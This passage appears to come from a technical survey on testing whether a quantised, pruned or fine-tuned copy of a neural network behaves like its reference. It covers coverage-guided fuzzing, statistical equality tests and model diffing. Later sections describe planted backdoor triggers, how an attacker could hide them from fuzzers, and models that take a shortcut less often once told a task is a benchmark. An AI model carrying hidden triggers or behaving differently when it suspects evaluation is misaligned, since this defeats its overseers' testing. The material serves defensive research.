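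For ordinary software, new behaviour usually means a line of code or a branch that no earlier input reached. Line and branch coverage reveal little about a neural network. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that a network's code mostly multiplies matrices and applies simple functions to the results, and that many of its branches depend on the size of the matrices, not on the numbers in them. A network will often run the same lines for two photographs of the same size, even if one shows a dog and the other a ship. Branch coverage is still somewhat useful for recompiled models because some faults depend on size. For example, the missing scaling step in vLLM's version of Qwen1 affected only long texts.

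### Three measures of coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons)

Here T is the set of test inputs, t is a threshold the tester chooses, and out(n, x) is the neuron's activation, often rescaled to between 0 and 1.

*k-multisection coverage* is finer. It divides the range of values each neuron produced on the training data into k equal sections, then measures the share of the sections across all neurons that the test inputs have reached.

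Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz uses a *nearest-neighbour rule* instead. It stores the activations of each input in the pool as a list of numbers. A new input counts as new coverage if its list is more than a distance L from every stored list.

The table applies all three to a layer of three neurons that each ranged from 0 to 1 in training. The threshold t is 0.5, k is 4 and L is 0.5.

| Activations | Neurons covered so far | Sections covered so far | Distance to nearest earlier list |
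|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 12 | None yet, so kept |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | 3 of 3 | 6 of 12 | 1.24, so kept |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | 3 of 3 | 6 of 12 | 0.80, so kept |

The third input activates the first two neurons together, which neither of the others did. The nearest-neighbour rule counts this as new coverage, but neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage don't, because they treat each neuron separately and each neuron had already taken a similar value. On the other hand, a fourth input with activations (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) would reach a new section of the third neuron's range, but TensorFuzz would discard it because it is only 0.2 from the third input.

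The distance L needs tuning. If it is tiny, almost every input counts as new and the pool fills with near-duplicates. If it is too large, the pool stops growing. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by storing only the logits, or the layer just before them.

The nearest-neighbour rule can guide input generation, but it doesn't work as a coverage score. It has no maximum, so coverage can't be expressed as a percentage, and the number of inputs it keeps depends on their order. For example, if L is 0.5 and a single neuron takes the values 0, 0.4 and 0.8 in that order, the rule keeps 0 and 0.8. If 0.4 comes first, it keeps only 0.4.

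### The TensorFuzz experiment

In 2018, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers and made a copy by truncating its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two models agreed on all 10,000 test images. Their coverage-guided tool, TensorFuzz, then added random noise to individual test images. For 70% of the images they tried, it found a nearby input on which the models disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found none.

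The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this is 102 of 255 brightness levels, whereas the digit boxes in the verification experiments mostly allowed changes of 3 to 6 levels. Odena and Goodfellow stayed near the test images so that nearly every altered image would still clearly show its digit. A limit of 0.5 would have let the fuzzer turn every digit into the same grey square. The 0.4 limit prevents this because a white stroke can darken only to 0.6 and a black background can brighten only to 0.4, so the stroke stays lighter than the background everywhere.

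A legible image may still be unrealistic. Few scanners produce heavy noise in every pixel, so a developer whose copy will see only clean scans might reasonably exclude such noisy images from the comparison. The 70% is also not an estimate of how often the copy will go wrong in use. Random search found no disagreements, so they probably fill only a very small part of the region around each image.

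Odena and Goodfellow's experiment shows that coverage guidance can beat random search. They did not try a search aimed directly at disagreements, so coverage may not be the best guide.

### Searching for disagreements directly

Later tools differ mainly in which inputs they favour. They include *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), DFLARE (Tian and colleagues) and *DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022). DiffChaser, from 2019, was the baseline for DFLARE and DiverGet.

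| Tool | Inputs the search favours | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | Those with activations unlike any seen before | Activations of f |
| DeepHunter | Those that raise one of six coverage measures | Activations of f |
| DiffChaser | Those on which a model's leading probabilities are close together | Output probabilities |
| DFLARE | Those that widen the gap between the two models' top probabilities, or give a new pair of outputs | Output probabilities of f and g |
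| DiverGet | Those that drive apart either the outputs or the internal activations of the two models | Output probabilities or activations of f and g |

DeepHunter mutates images in eight ways, including blurring, rotating and changing the contrast. It moves, scales, shears or rotates an image at most once and limits how much pixel values can change, so that the picture keeps its meaning. When testing a single model, this allows the original label to serve as the expected answer, so a rotated 4 should still be classified as a 4. These limits matter less when comparing a model with a reference, because f supplies the expected answer for any input, and the mutated input only has to be one that somebody cares about.

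Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on the original models for 24 hours per coverage measure, then replayed the resulting tests on 16-bit copies. For the digit classifier LeNet-5, they found between 23 and 100 disagreements, depending on the measure, although the seed images had produced none. They did not run an unguided search, so the results rank the measures but do not show how much guidance helped. Truncating every weight sometimes caused slightly fewer disagreements than truncating half of them, perhaps because some of the errors cancelled out.

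DiffChaser looks for near-ties, which is sensible for rounding damage but says nothing about whether the copy has changed. Even if g were an exact copy of f, the search would keep heading for near-ties. DFLARE compares the two models at every step. For an input on which they still agree, its score is

H(x) = |p_f(x) − p_g(x)| / 0.001 + N(x)

where p_f(x) and p_g(x) are the two models' top probabilities. N(x) is 1 if the search has not yet seen a similar pair of outputs, and 0 otherwise. DFLARE moves to the mutated input if its score is at least as high as the current one's. The novelty term is worth as much as a gap of 0.001. If the current input has a gap of 0.0400 and the mutated one has a gap of 0.0395, DFLARE will still move if the new outputs are unfamiliar.

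This small allowance greatly improves the search. Tian and colleagues tested 21 pairs of models, each with 500 seeds and a limit of three minutes per seed. DFLARE found a disagreement from every seed, using about 25 queries on average. One query means running both models once. Without the novelty term, its average success rate fell to 83%. On one quantised digit classifier it fell to 41%, and the successful searches took about 8,100 queries instead of 84. A search that accepts only wider gaps can get stuck on an input where every small change narrows the gap, even though both models still give the same label.

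DiffChaser's success rate averaged 96% on the smaller images but only 12 to 21% on three large classifiers. It needed thousands of queries per seed, partly because it evaluates a whole population of images at each step, while DFLARE evaluates one.

DiverGet can run the same search with either a coverage objective or a direct one, which allows a cleaner comparison between them. Haj Yahmed and colleagues applied it to satellite-style images with over a hundred colour bands, using distortions that experts considered realistic, such as missing lines and sensor noise. The direct objective was the distance between the models' output probabilities. The coverage objective compared which k-multisection sections the two models' neurons fell into. In four settings, 8 to 22% of the generated images caused disagreements under the direct objective, compared with 1 to 10% under the coverage objective. The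 coverage objective produced slightly more varied distortions, with an average distance from one another about 5% greater.

The gap between top probabilities is still a rough guide to changed labels. As with ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence, two outputs can be far apart and give the same label, or close together and give different ones. A search for changed labels could instead take f's top class and maximise

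(g's highest score for any other class) − (g's score for f's top class)

which is positive exactly when the labels differ.

Starting from seeds with a small margin between the model's top two probabilities also saves time, at least for quantised copies. Hu and colleagues used this margin to separate images and texts that caused disagreements from those that did not. Their classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.97, depending on the model and data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attacks designed to fool one model are a poor substitute. Tian and colleagues made 10,000 such images for each of three digit classifiers, and an average of 18.6 per classifier caused a disagreement between the original and its compressed copy.

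The number of queries a search needs can separate good copies from bad ones even when the success rate can't because the search succeeds from every seed. Tian and colleagues changed between 10 and 50% of the weights in three networks and found that disagreements became steadily easier to find as more weights were changed. They also made 13 copies of an image classifier, pruning a different layer in each. The copies' accuracies were all within 0.13 percentage points of each other, yet disagreements were much easier to find when the pruned layer was near the input.

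Coverage is most useful when no direct objective can measure progress toward a failure. In another experiment, Odena and Goodfellow searched for inputs that made a poorly implemented digit classifier produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0/0. An ordinary output does not show how close the calculation is to failing. TensorFuzz found such an input in all ten runs, while ten random searches of 100,000 samples each found none.

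### The dispute over neuron coverage

Researchers began questioning neuron coverage soon after its introduction. One complaint is that a handful of inputs can satisfy it. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random digit images activated nearly every neuron in a classifier, but in *DeepXplore* the full set of 10,000 digit images covered only 58 to 84% of the neurons in three networks.

A coverage figure means little unless the tester also reports the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured the coverage of ordinary images on eight networks before any search. Coverage ranged from 68 to 96% with a threshold of 0, but averaged only 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

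Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because a search can stall long before it reaches 100% coverage. When DeepHunter used neuron coverage on ResNet-20, an image classifier, coverage rose from 7.5% to 10.8%, then both coverage and the input pool stopped growing. The tests revealed no disagreements between the model and its 16-bit copy, while tests guided by the other five coverage measures revealed between 42 and 71.

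A more serious concern is that higher coverage may not mean finding more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to two standard attacks that rewarded activating neurons more evenly, which raised coverage. They generated 2,095 sets of 100 test images and calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

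Other work points the same way:

- *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from searches that were already looking for ways to fool the model.
- Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided attacks with attacks that use gradients. The coverage-driven method was the less effective one, according to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

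Harel-Canada and colleagues found a lack of correlation, and they conclude only that neuron coverage makes a poor goal for generating tests, not that it is useless. Their method of raising coverage may also have weakened the attacks directly, since the average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as they increased the weight of the extra term. A "fault" in their study is an image that fools one model, not a disagreement between two models.

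Newer measures are meant to fix these weaknesses. Neural Coverage, from 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely activations vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that adding tests can lower the score. If two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original inputs are still in the test set. Neural Coverage avoids this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the scores for one network differed by up to 10.42%.

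Kim and colleagues also defend coverage as a record of what the tests have exercised, which is separate from how well they find faults. A test set made only of edge cases may expose many faults but have low coverage because it leaves most ordinary behaviour untried. To measure fault-finding, they recommend planting known faults in models and counting how many a test set detects.

That advice suits a comparison with a reference especially well, since a model with a planted fault is a modified copy. In a small trial, they made 101 faulty versions of image classifiers. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and images nudged towards the boundary between two classes, without changing the original model's answer, exposed 46. The difference is too small to prove much, but a developer could test any input generator this way before relying on it, by planting changes like those the comparison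 should catch.

### Covering the copy as well

TensorFuzz ran both models but measured coverage only on the 32-bit reference. This can miss behaviour that exists only in the copy. Suppose an attacker adds one neuron to g that sums three pixels that are 0 in ordinary digit images. A later neuron changes the answer only if the sum exceeds 2.5, so all three pixels have to be 1.

A fuzzer that switches on one of the 784 pixels at a time will sometimes hit one of the three trigger pixels, which raises the planted neuron's activation from 0 to 1. If the fuzzer tracks activations in g, it saves that image and continues from there. It needs about 1,400 mutations on average to find all three pixels, assuming it always continues from the latest image it saved. If it couldn't detect partial progress, it would have to pick the right three pixels at once from about 80 million combinations. A direct objective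 doesn't detect partial progress either, because f and g produce identical outputs until the third pixel is on. A careful attacker could hide the change in activation, for instance by spreading the sum over many neurons so that each one changes very little.

The simplest way to combine the two models' recorded activations is to join the two lists and apply the nearest-neighbour rule to the result. But most of the variation between inputs is common to both models and can hide how the models differ. The table shows a layer with two neurons.

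| Input | Activations in f | Activations in g | Difference, g − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | (5.1, 2) | (0.1, 0) |
| B | (1, 6) | (1.1, 6) | (0.1, 0) |
| C | (5, 2) | (5.1, 2.6) | (0.1, 0.6) |

With f alone, the fuzzer discards C because it looks identical to A. With the joined lists and L = 1, the fuzzer keeps B, which is 8 away from A, but still discards C, which is only 0.6 away. With the differences and L = 0.2, it discards B and keeps C. C is the more promising input for finding where a copy differs from its reference, because g's second neuron moved in a way that it did not on A or B.

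Like differential verification, covering differences works only if the neurons in f and g correspond. It also concentrates the search on places where the models already diverge, so a checker might keep two pools of inputs, one for those that produce new differences and one for those that produce new activations in either model.

DiverGet's coverage objective also uses both models, but it compares which section of its range each neuron falls in for a given input. If a layer has 100 neurons and 90 of them fall in the same section in both models, the models share 90 of the 110 sections they cover in total, a similarity of 0.82. The search favors inputs that lower this similarity. The objective does not reward an input for being different from earlier ones, and it treats all mismatches alike. With section boundaries at multiples of 0.25, a neuron whose value changes from 0.249 to 0.251 between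 the models counts as much as one that changes from 0.1 to 0.9. This may be one reason the direct objective found more disagreements.

The checker cannot always read the copy's activations. Tian and colleagues note that software for running compressed models on phones usually returns only the final output. In that case, the checker can measure coverage over pairs of outputs from the two models, as DFLARE does. It can also run the copy's weights in software that exposes the activations, then confirm each counterexample on the phone.

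### Prompts for language models

The same loop can be applied to text with different mutations. Odena and Goodfellow tested it on a small model trained to generate Shakespeare one character at a time. Their fuzzer added, deleted or replaced single characters in the prompt and measured coverage on the model's internal state after it processed the prompt. In 24 hours, the fuzzer got the model to generate six of ten banned words, compared with one for a random search of the same length. They ran each method only once, on a single model, so the result is only weak evidence that coverage can help with text.

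Single-character changes mostly produce typing errors. To reach other kinds of behaviour, a fuzzer can replace a name or a date, translate a sentence, reorder the instructions or insert a passage from another prompt in the pool. These mutations can change the prompt's meaning, since f will answer the new prompt too. But even a small edit can move a prompt into D, so the fuzzer has to check after every mutation whether the prompt is in D. In the Norvia example, "Where was Norvia's head office in 2015?" is outside D, and changing the year to one after the move puts it inside.

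A *grammar* avoids part of this problem by building prompts from labelled pieces, much as Csmith builds programs. With four kinds of question, 500 companies and five languages, it can produce 10,000 prompts. Because the generator chooses the company and question, it can determine exactly whether each prompt is in D. However, a grammar can't produce a kind of prompt that its author did not think of.

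A language model can write much more varied prompts, but many will be near-duplicates, and a classifier is needed to decide which are in D. Coverage can filter out the near-duplicates if the fuzzer runs each new prompt through f and g and keeps it only when its last-token activations are at least a distance L from those of every prompt already kept. L must be larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, or the fuzzer will count numerical noise as new behaviour.

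Neuron coverage is an especially poor fit for long prompts, because every token gives each neuron another chance to activate. If a neuron activates on 1% of tokens, independently each time, the chance that it activates at least once in a 500-token prompt is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, so a single long prompt could cover almost the whole network. Measuring coverage at one fixed position, such as the last token, avoids this problem.

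For a fine-tuned copy, the seeds should include prompts close to the fine-tuning data but outside D, as well as some distant ones.

A fuzzer can treat a whole conversation as one input and change, insert, delete or swap the user's messages, but the replies after each change no longer fit and the models have to generate them again. If f and g each continue from their own replies, the two conversations may soon be about different things. As with single answers, the checker can give both models f's text instead, but this misses cases in which g's own earlier replies cause errors in its later ones.

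With 100 possible messages and ten turns, there are 10²⁰ conversations. Suppose g misbehaves only after two particular messages in a particular order. Trying pairs at random takes 10,000 attempts on average. If the first message leaves a recognisable trace in g's activations, the fuzzer can find that message in about 100 attempts, save the conversation, and find the second in about 100 more. This speedup depends on recording the layer and token position where the trace appears, which the checker usually won't know in advance.

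## Comparing random outputs, and what a clean run shows

The searches in the previous section save an input as soon as f and g disagree on it. This is harder with language models, which usually pick each token at random, so two runs of the same model can give different outputs. Suppose f answers a question "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. Two runs of f then give different answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so one "Yes" from f and one "No" from g are almost no evidence that g has changed. For long answers, even an exact copy will rarely repeat the original's text. If two runs match at each token with probability 95%, they match for 200 tokens about once in 28,500 attempts.

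### Why temperature zero does not always help

A setting called *temperature*, T, controls the randomness. The software divides each logit by T before applying softmax:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software takes the token with the highest logit. Repeated runs should then give identical outputs, but often they don't.

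The main cause is *batching*, where a server processes several users' requests together. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds the terms of long sums, and therefore how it rounds the results.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that individual operations can give the same result every time if the batch size is fixed. But the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, a company that identified this varying load as the primary reason nearly all language model services give varying results.

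Several groups measured the effect in 2025:

- Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With *batch-invariant* operations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.
- The developers of SGLang got up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one prompt. Their deterministic mode produced one output in every test but was about 34% slower on average (LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)).
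- Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 runs, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,200 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, neither varied at all on that contest.

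Reasoning models are affected more because they write long answers, and one changed token can change everything after it. In one pair of runs, Yuan and colleagues found that "know" was more likely than "have" in the first run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more likely in the second (46.65% to 46.64%).

### Comparing the reference with itself

Before attributing a difference to g, a checker needs to know how much f varies. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through a small model alone twice, then in a batch of 32. The second run alone, an *identity control*, changed nothing. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all positions.

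Rare changes like these can still affect many answers. In another of their experiments, 53.8% of generated answers to school mathematics problems differed in at least one place when the batch size was 32 instead of 1.

The baseline has to use the same conditions as the comparison. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. With 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect. Someone who measured the baseline only at 512 tokens would conclude that f never varies and then blame g for ordinary batching noise at 384.

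The size of the noise also helps show which disagreements batching could have caused. In bfloat16, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap were no larger than 0.375, so if g changes a token where f's top choice led by 2, batching is very unlikely to be the cause.

When the models sample at random, comparing disagreement rates is not enough. Suppose f still says "Yes" 60% of the time but g says it 70%. The two disagree on 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 46%, of paired runs. That is *less* than the 48% for f against itself, so a checker looking for extra disagreements would pass g. The calculation also has to include how often g agrees with itself:

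| Pair | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|
| f and f | 0.52 |
| g and g | 0.58 |
| f and g | 0.54 |

Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives 0.52 + 0.58 − 1.08 = 0.02. Two identical models would give 0.

### Model equality testing

A *two-sample test* asks whether two sets of random results could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, base theirs on the calculation above, whose general form is the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

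MMD = E[k(y_f, y_f′)] + E[k(y_g, y_g′)] − 2E[k(y_f, y_g)]

Here E means the average, y_f and y_f′ are two separate answers from f to the same prompt, and k measures how similar two answers are. In the example, k was 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Long answers almost never match exactly, which makes that score useless for them, so Gao and colleagues count the positions where both answers have the same token.

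The MMD calculated from a limited sample is rarely exactly 0, even for identical models. To see how large it can get by chance, the checker can run a *permutation test*, which mixes the answers from f and g, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD, many times. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the checker rejects the hypothesis that the models are equal. Identical models will fail this test about 5% of the time.

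Gao and colleagues compared five Llama and Mistral models with quantised or watermarked copies. Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. They asked the models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts and collected an average of ten answers per extract, each up to 50 tokens long. The test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference, had a median of 77.4%, but it was much lower for 16-bit copies of the 32-bit originals. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

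Counting matching positions can miss differences between models. Suppose f answers two questions "yes, yes" or "no, no" with equal probability, and g answers "yes, no" or "no, yes" with equal probability. The models never output the same pair of answers, but both answer "yes" half the time at each position, so the MMD is 0 and no number of samples would reveal the difference.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven failed, meaning that they differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. A failed test does not show whether the provider quantised the model, used different sampling settings or made a mistake.

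*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of commercial models. The test flagged one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" as different from OpenAI's. The paper warns that passing shows a match only on the prompts tested.

### Using token probabilities

A sampled answer contains less information than the probabilities it was drawn from. A checker who sees only answers needs hundreds of runs to estimate that "Yes" has a probability of 60%, while a service that returns probabilities gives a close estimate in one run.

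*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares two models by sending each the single letter "x" ten times and requesting one output token with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. It averages each token's log-probability over the ten requests, takes the absolute difference between the two models' averages, and then averages these differences over all tokens. A permutation test shows whether the result is larger than run-to-run noise would produce.

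They tried this on 290 copies of five models, each copy altered by fine-tuning, pruning or adding random noise to the weights. To establish the baseline, they compared each original with itself 1,000 times. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a comparison with an altered copy scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
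|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though all three methods struggled with low-rank adapters. It works on a prompt as uninformative as "x" because most modifications change weights throughout the model. But a planted change that is active only on a rare trigger might not affect the output for "x". Many services also don't return probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues checked working services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, and found that only 23% returned them.

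A test this sensitive suits a customer who wants to know whether anything has changed, including the server's hardware. It is less useful for a developer who has just quantised a model, because they already know that f and g differ and need to know whether the difference is small enough.

### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary test starts by assuming that the models are equal and looks for evidence against it. A checker who wants the models to pass can therefore collect very few samples. An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the difference is at least some margin Δ, and the copy passes only if the data rule that out:

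- **Starting assumption:** |p_f − p_g| ≥ Δ
- **Conclusion if the test succeeds:** |p_f − p_g| < Δ

For example, p_f and p_g could be the proportions of prompts outside D that the two models refuse to answer. The checker calculates a 90% confidence interval for their difference and passes the copy if the whole interval lies between −Δ and Δ. A copy whose true difference is Δ or more then has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

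Suppose Δ is 2 percentage points, f refuses 10% of its prompts and g refuses 11.2% of a separate sample.

| Prompts per model | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.1 to 3.5 points | Finds no difference | Fails |
| 10,000 | 0.5 to 1.9 points | Finds a difference | Passes |

The two tests give opposite verdicts in both rows. 1,000 prompts are too few to establish anything. With 10,000, g clearly refuses more often, but the difference is smaller than the maximum the developer allowed. The developer must choose Δ before seeing the results, for the same reason as D. As with accuracy, a small difference in refusal rates does not show that the models refuse the same prompts.

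### What zero differences show

Now suppose that each test has a clear result, as when both models run in a repeatable mode, and that n tests find no undeclared differences. If such differences occur at rate p, the probability of missing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. After 100,000 clean tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000.

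That leaves plenty of room for rare failures. If g differs from f on one input in a million, 100,000 tests will find a difference with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a difference affects one prompt in a million, it takes about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. In a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, the same difference would appear about 100 times a day.

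The bound also requires the tests to be independent random draws from the same distribution as the prompts in use. A generator that inserts 100 names into each of 1,000 templates makes 100,000 prompts, but if the name never matters, these amount to only 1,000 independent tests and the bound is 0.3%. The distributions can differ if the checker knows that no prompt is more than r times as common in use as in testing, but the bound then becomes 3r/n. With r = 100, 100,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.3%.

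A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks the independence assumption because it builds each input from earlier ones. A million clean tests might include hundreds of thousands of variations on one photograph. The fuzzer may be better than random sampling at finding a difference, but when it finds none, using its number of tests as n in 3/n doesn't give a valid bound. A checker can run the fuzzer first to look for differences, then draw a separate random sample to calculate the bound.

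### Estimating what remains unseen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to find. If many of the species in a sample appear only once, there are probably more to come. The *Good–Turing estimate* turns this into a number:

chance that the next observation is a new species ≈ (species seen exactly once) / (observations so far)

Software testers treat each distinct behaviour of a program as a species. For two models, a species could be a combination of topic, type of answer and type of disagreement. If 10,000 random prompts produce 12 species that each appear exactly once, the chance that the next prompt produces a new species is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. If no test has found an undeclared difference, the first one found will be a new species. The 0.12% is therefore also an estimated upper limit on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next prompt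 reveals an undeclared difference.

The result depends on how finely the checker divides behaviour into species. If the species are very broad, there may be none that appears only once. The estimate is then zero even though there is still some risk, so 3/n is the safer figure.

Fuzzing also makes the standard estimate less reliable, because a fuzzer's chance of reaching a particular fault goes up as it saves better starting points, and the estimate does not allow for this. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the risk in coverage-guided testing, and they proposed corrections.

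### When someone has hidden the difference

These calculations don't help against an attacker who can make the difference as rare as they like, for example by making it appear only after one particular sequence of ten tokens. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant changes that no efficient test of its answers can find and that, for certain training methods, even inspecting the weights can't reveal.

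Some defences work without finding the planted change. The simplest is to discard the supplied copy and make a new one from the reference, which is practical when the modification is a fixed procedure such as rounding. Another is to limit what g can do alone. The software could let g draft an email by itself but delete a file only if f independently outputs the same action. A trigger that exists only in g then cannot cause the deletion, but running f as well loses some of the savings from compression.

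A third defence changes the inputs. Suppose the correct output is always 3x, and an attacker has made g wrong at x = 7. Instead of asking for g(7), the user picks a random number r, say 20, and calculates g(27) − g(20) = 81 − 60 = 21, so g never receives the input 7. If g is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating the calculation with other values of r makes an error rarer still. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea. The method works only when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule, and nobody knows of such a rule for ordinary language. A user could have a trusted model paraphrase each prompt before g receives it, but that removes only triggers that depend on exact wording.

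### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently when tested even if nobody planted a trigger. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic's own audit examined the model's internal activity and, in 43% of transcripts, linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about which way those choices changed.

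*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the change directly. It gave two versions of Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark. These results are tentative because they come from a single task and the work took only a couple of days.

| | Fable 5.1 took the shortcut | Fable 5.2 took the shortcut | Difference |
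|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

Comparing the two versions only with the line present would have shown twice the difference. Testing can also understate a difference. If g misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test, f and g may look identical when tested. This undermines the 3/n bound too, because if a model can tell test prompts from real ones, the two sets don't come from the same distribution. Replaying recorded prompts from real use, with the same system prompt and tools, gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Adding an explicit test notice to a random half of these prompts would show how much the notice changes each model's behaviour.

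## Finding what changed in a language model

The tests in the previous section can show that two models differ, or how often they differ in some respect the checker chose in advance, such as refusals. They don't describe changes that nobody thought to measure. If a fine-tuned copy answers 10,000 prompts outside D differently, a short description such as "g now recommends risky investments" would be much more useful to a developer deciding whether to release it than a list of 10,000 counterexamples.

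Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write the standard tests for new models, so the tests cover only risks people have already thought of. For example, an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering reached the public in April 2025. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that comparing the update with the previous version might have exposed the change before release, although nobody has tested this.

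*Model diffing* means comparing two models to find and describe what changed. Some methods compare outputs and others compare internal activations. OpenAI notes that the approach needs two closely related models, only one of which shows an unwanted behaviour. A developer with a trusted reference f and a modified copy g usually has such a pair.

### Hypotheses from answers

The simplest approach is to have a language model read both sets of answers and suggest what changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this in five steps:

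1. Send both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences together.
4. Have a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "g gives shorter answers".
5. Test each hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts.

The fresh prompts are necessary because some patterns in the first 1,000 pairs of answers will be coincidences. For each new pair, a judge (another language model) decides whether the behaviour is stronger in f's answer, stronger in g's, or absent from both. Each hypothesis then gets two scores:

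frequency = (prompts where the judge picks either model) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis) / (prompts where the judge picks either model)

Suppose one hypothesis applies to 17 of the 500 prompts and identifies the right model every time. Another applies to 499 and is right on 258 and wrong on 241. Both have 17 more right verdicts than wrong ones, so a score that combined frequency and accuracy could rank them equally. But random guessing would get 17 out of 17 only about once in 131,000 attempts, while it would often do as well as the second hypothesis.

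Kempf and colleagues got a result like the first one when they compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, which is 17 prompts out of 500. They also found that the copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

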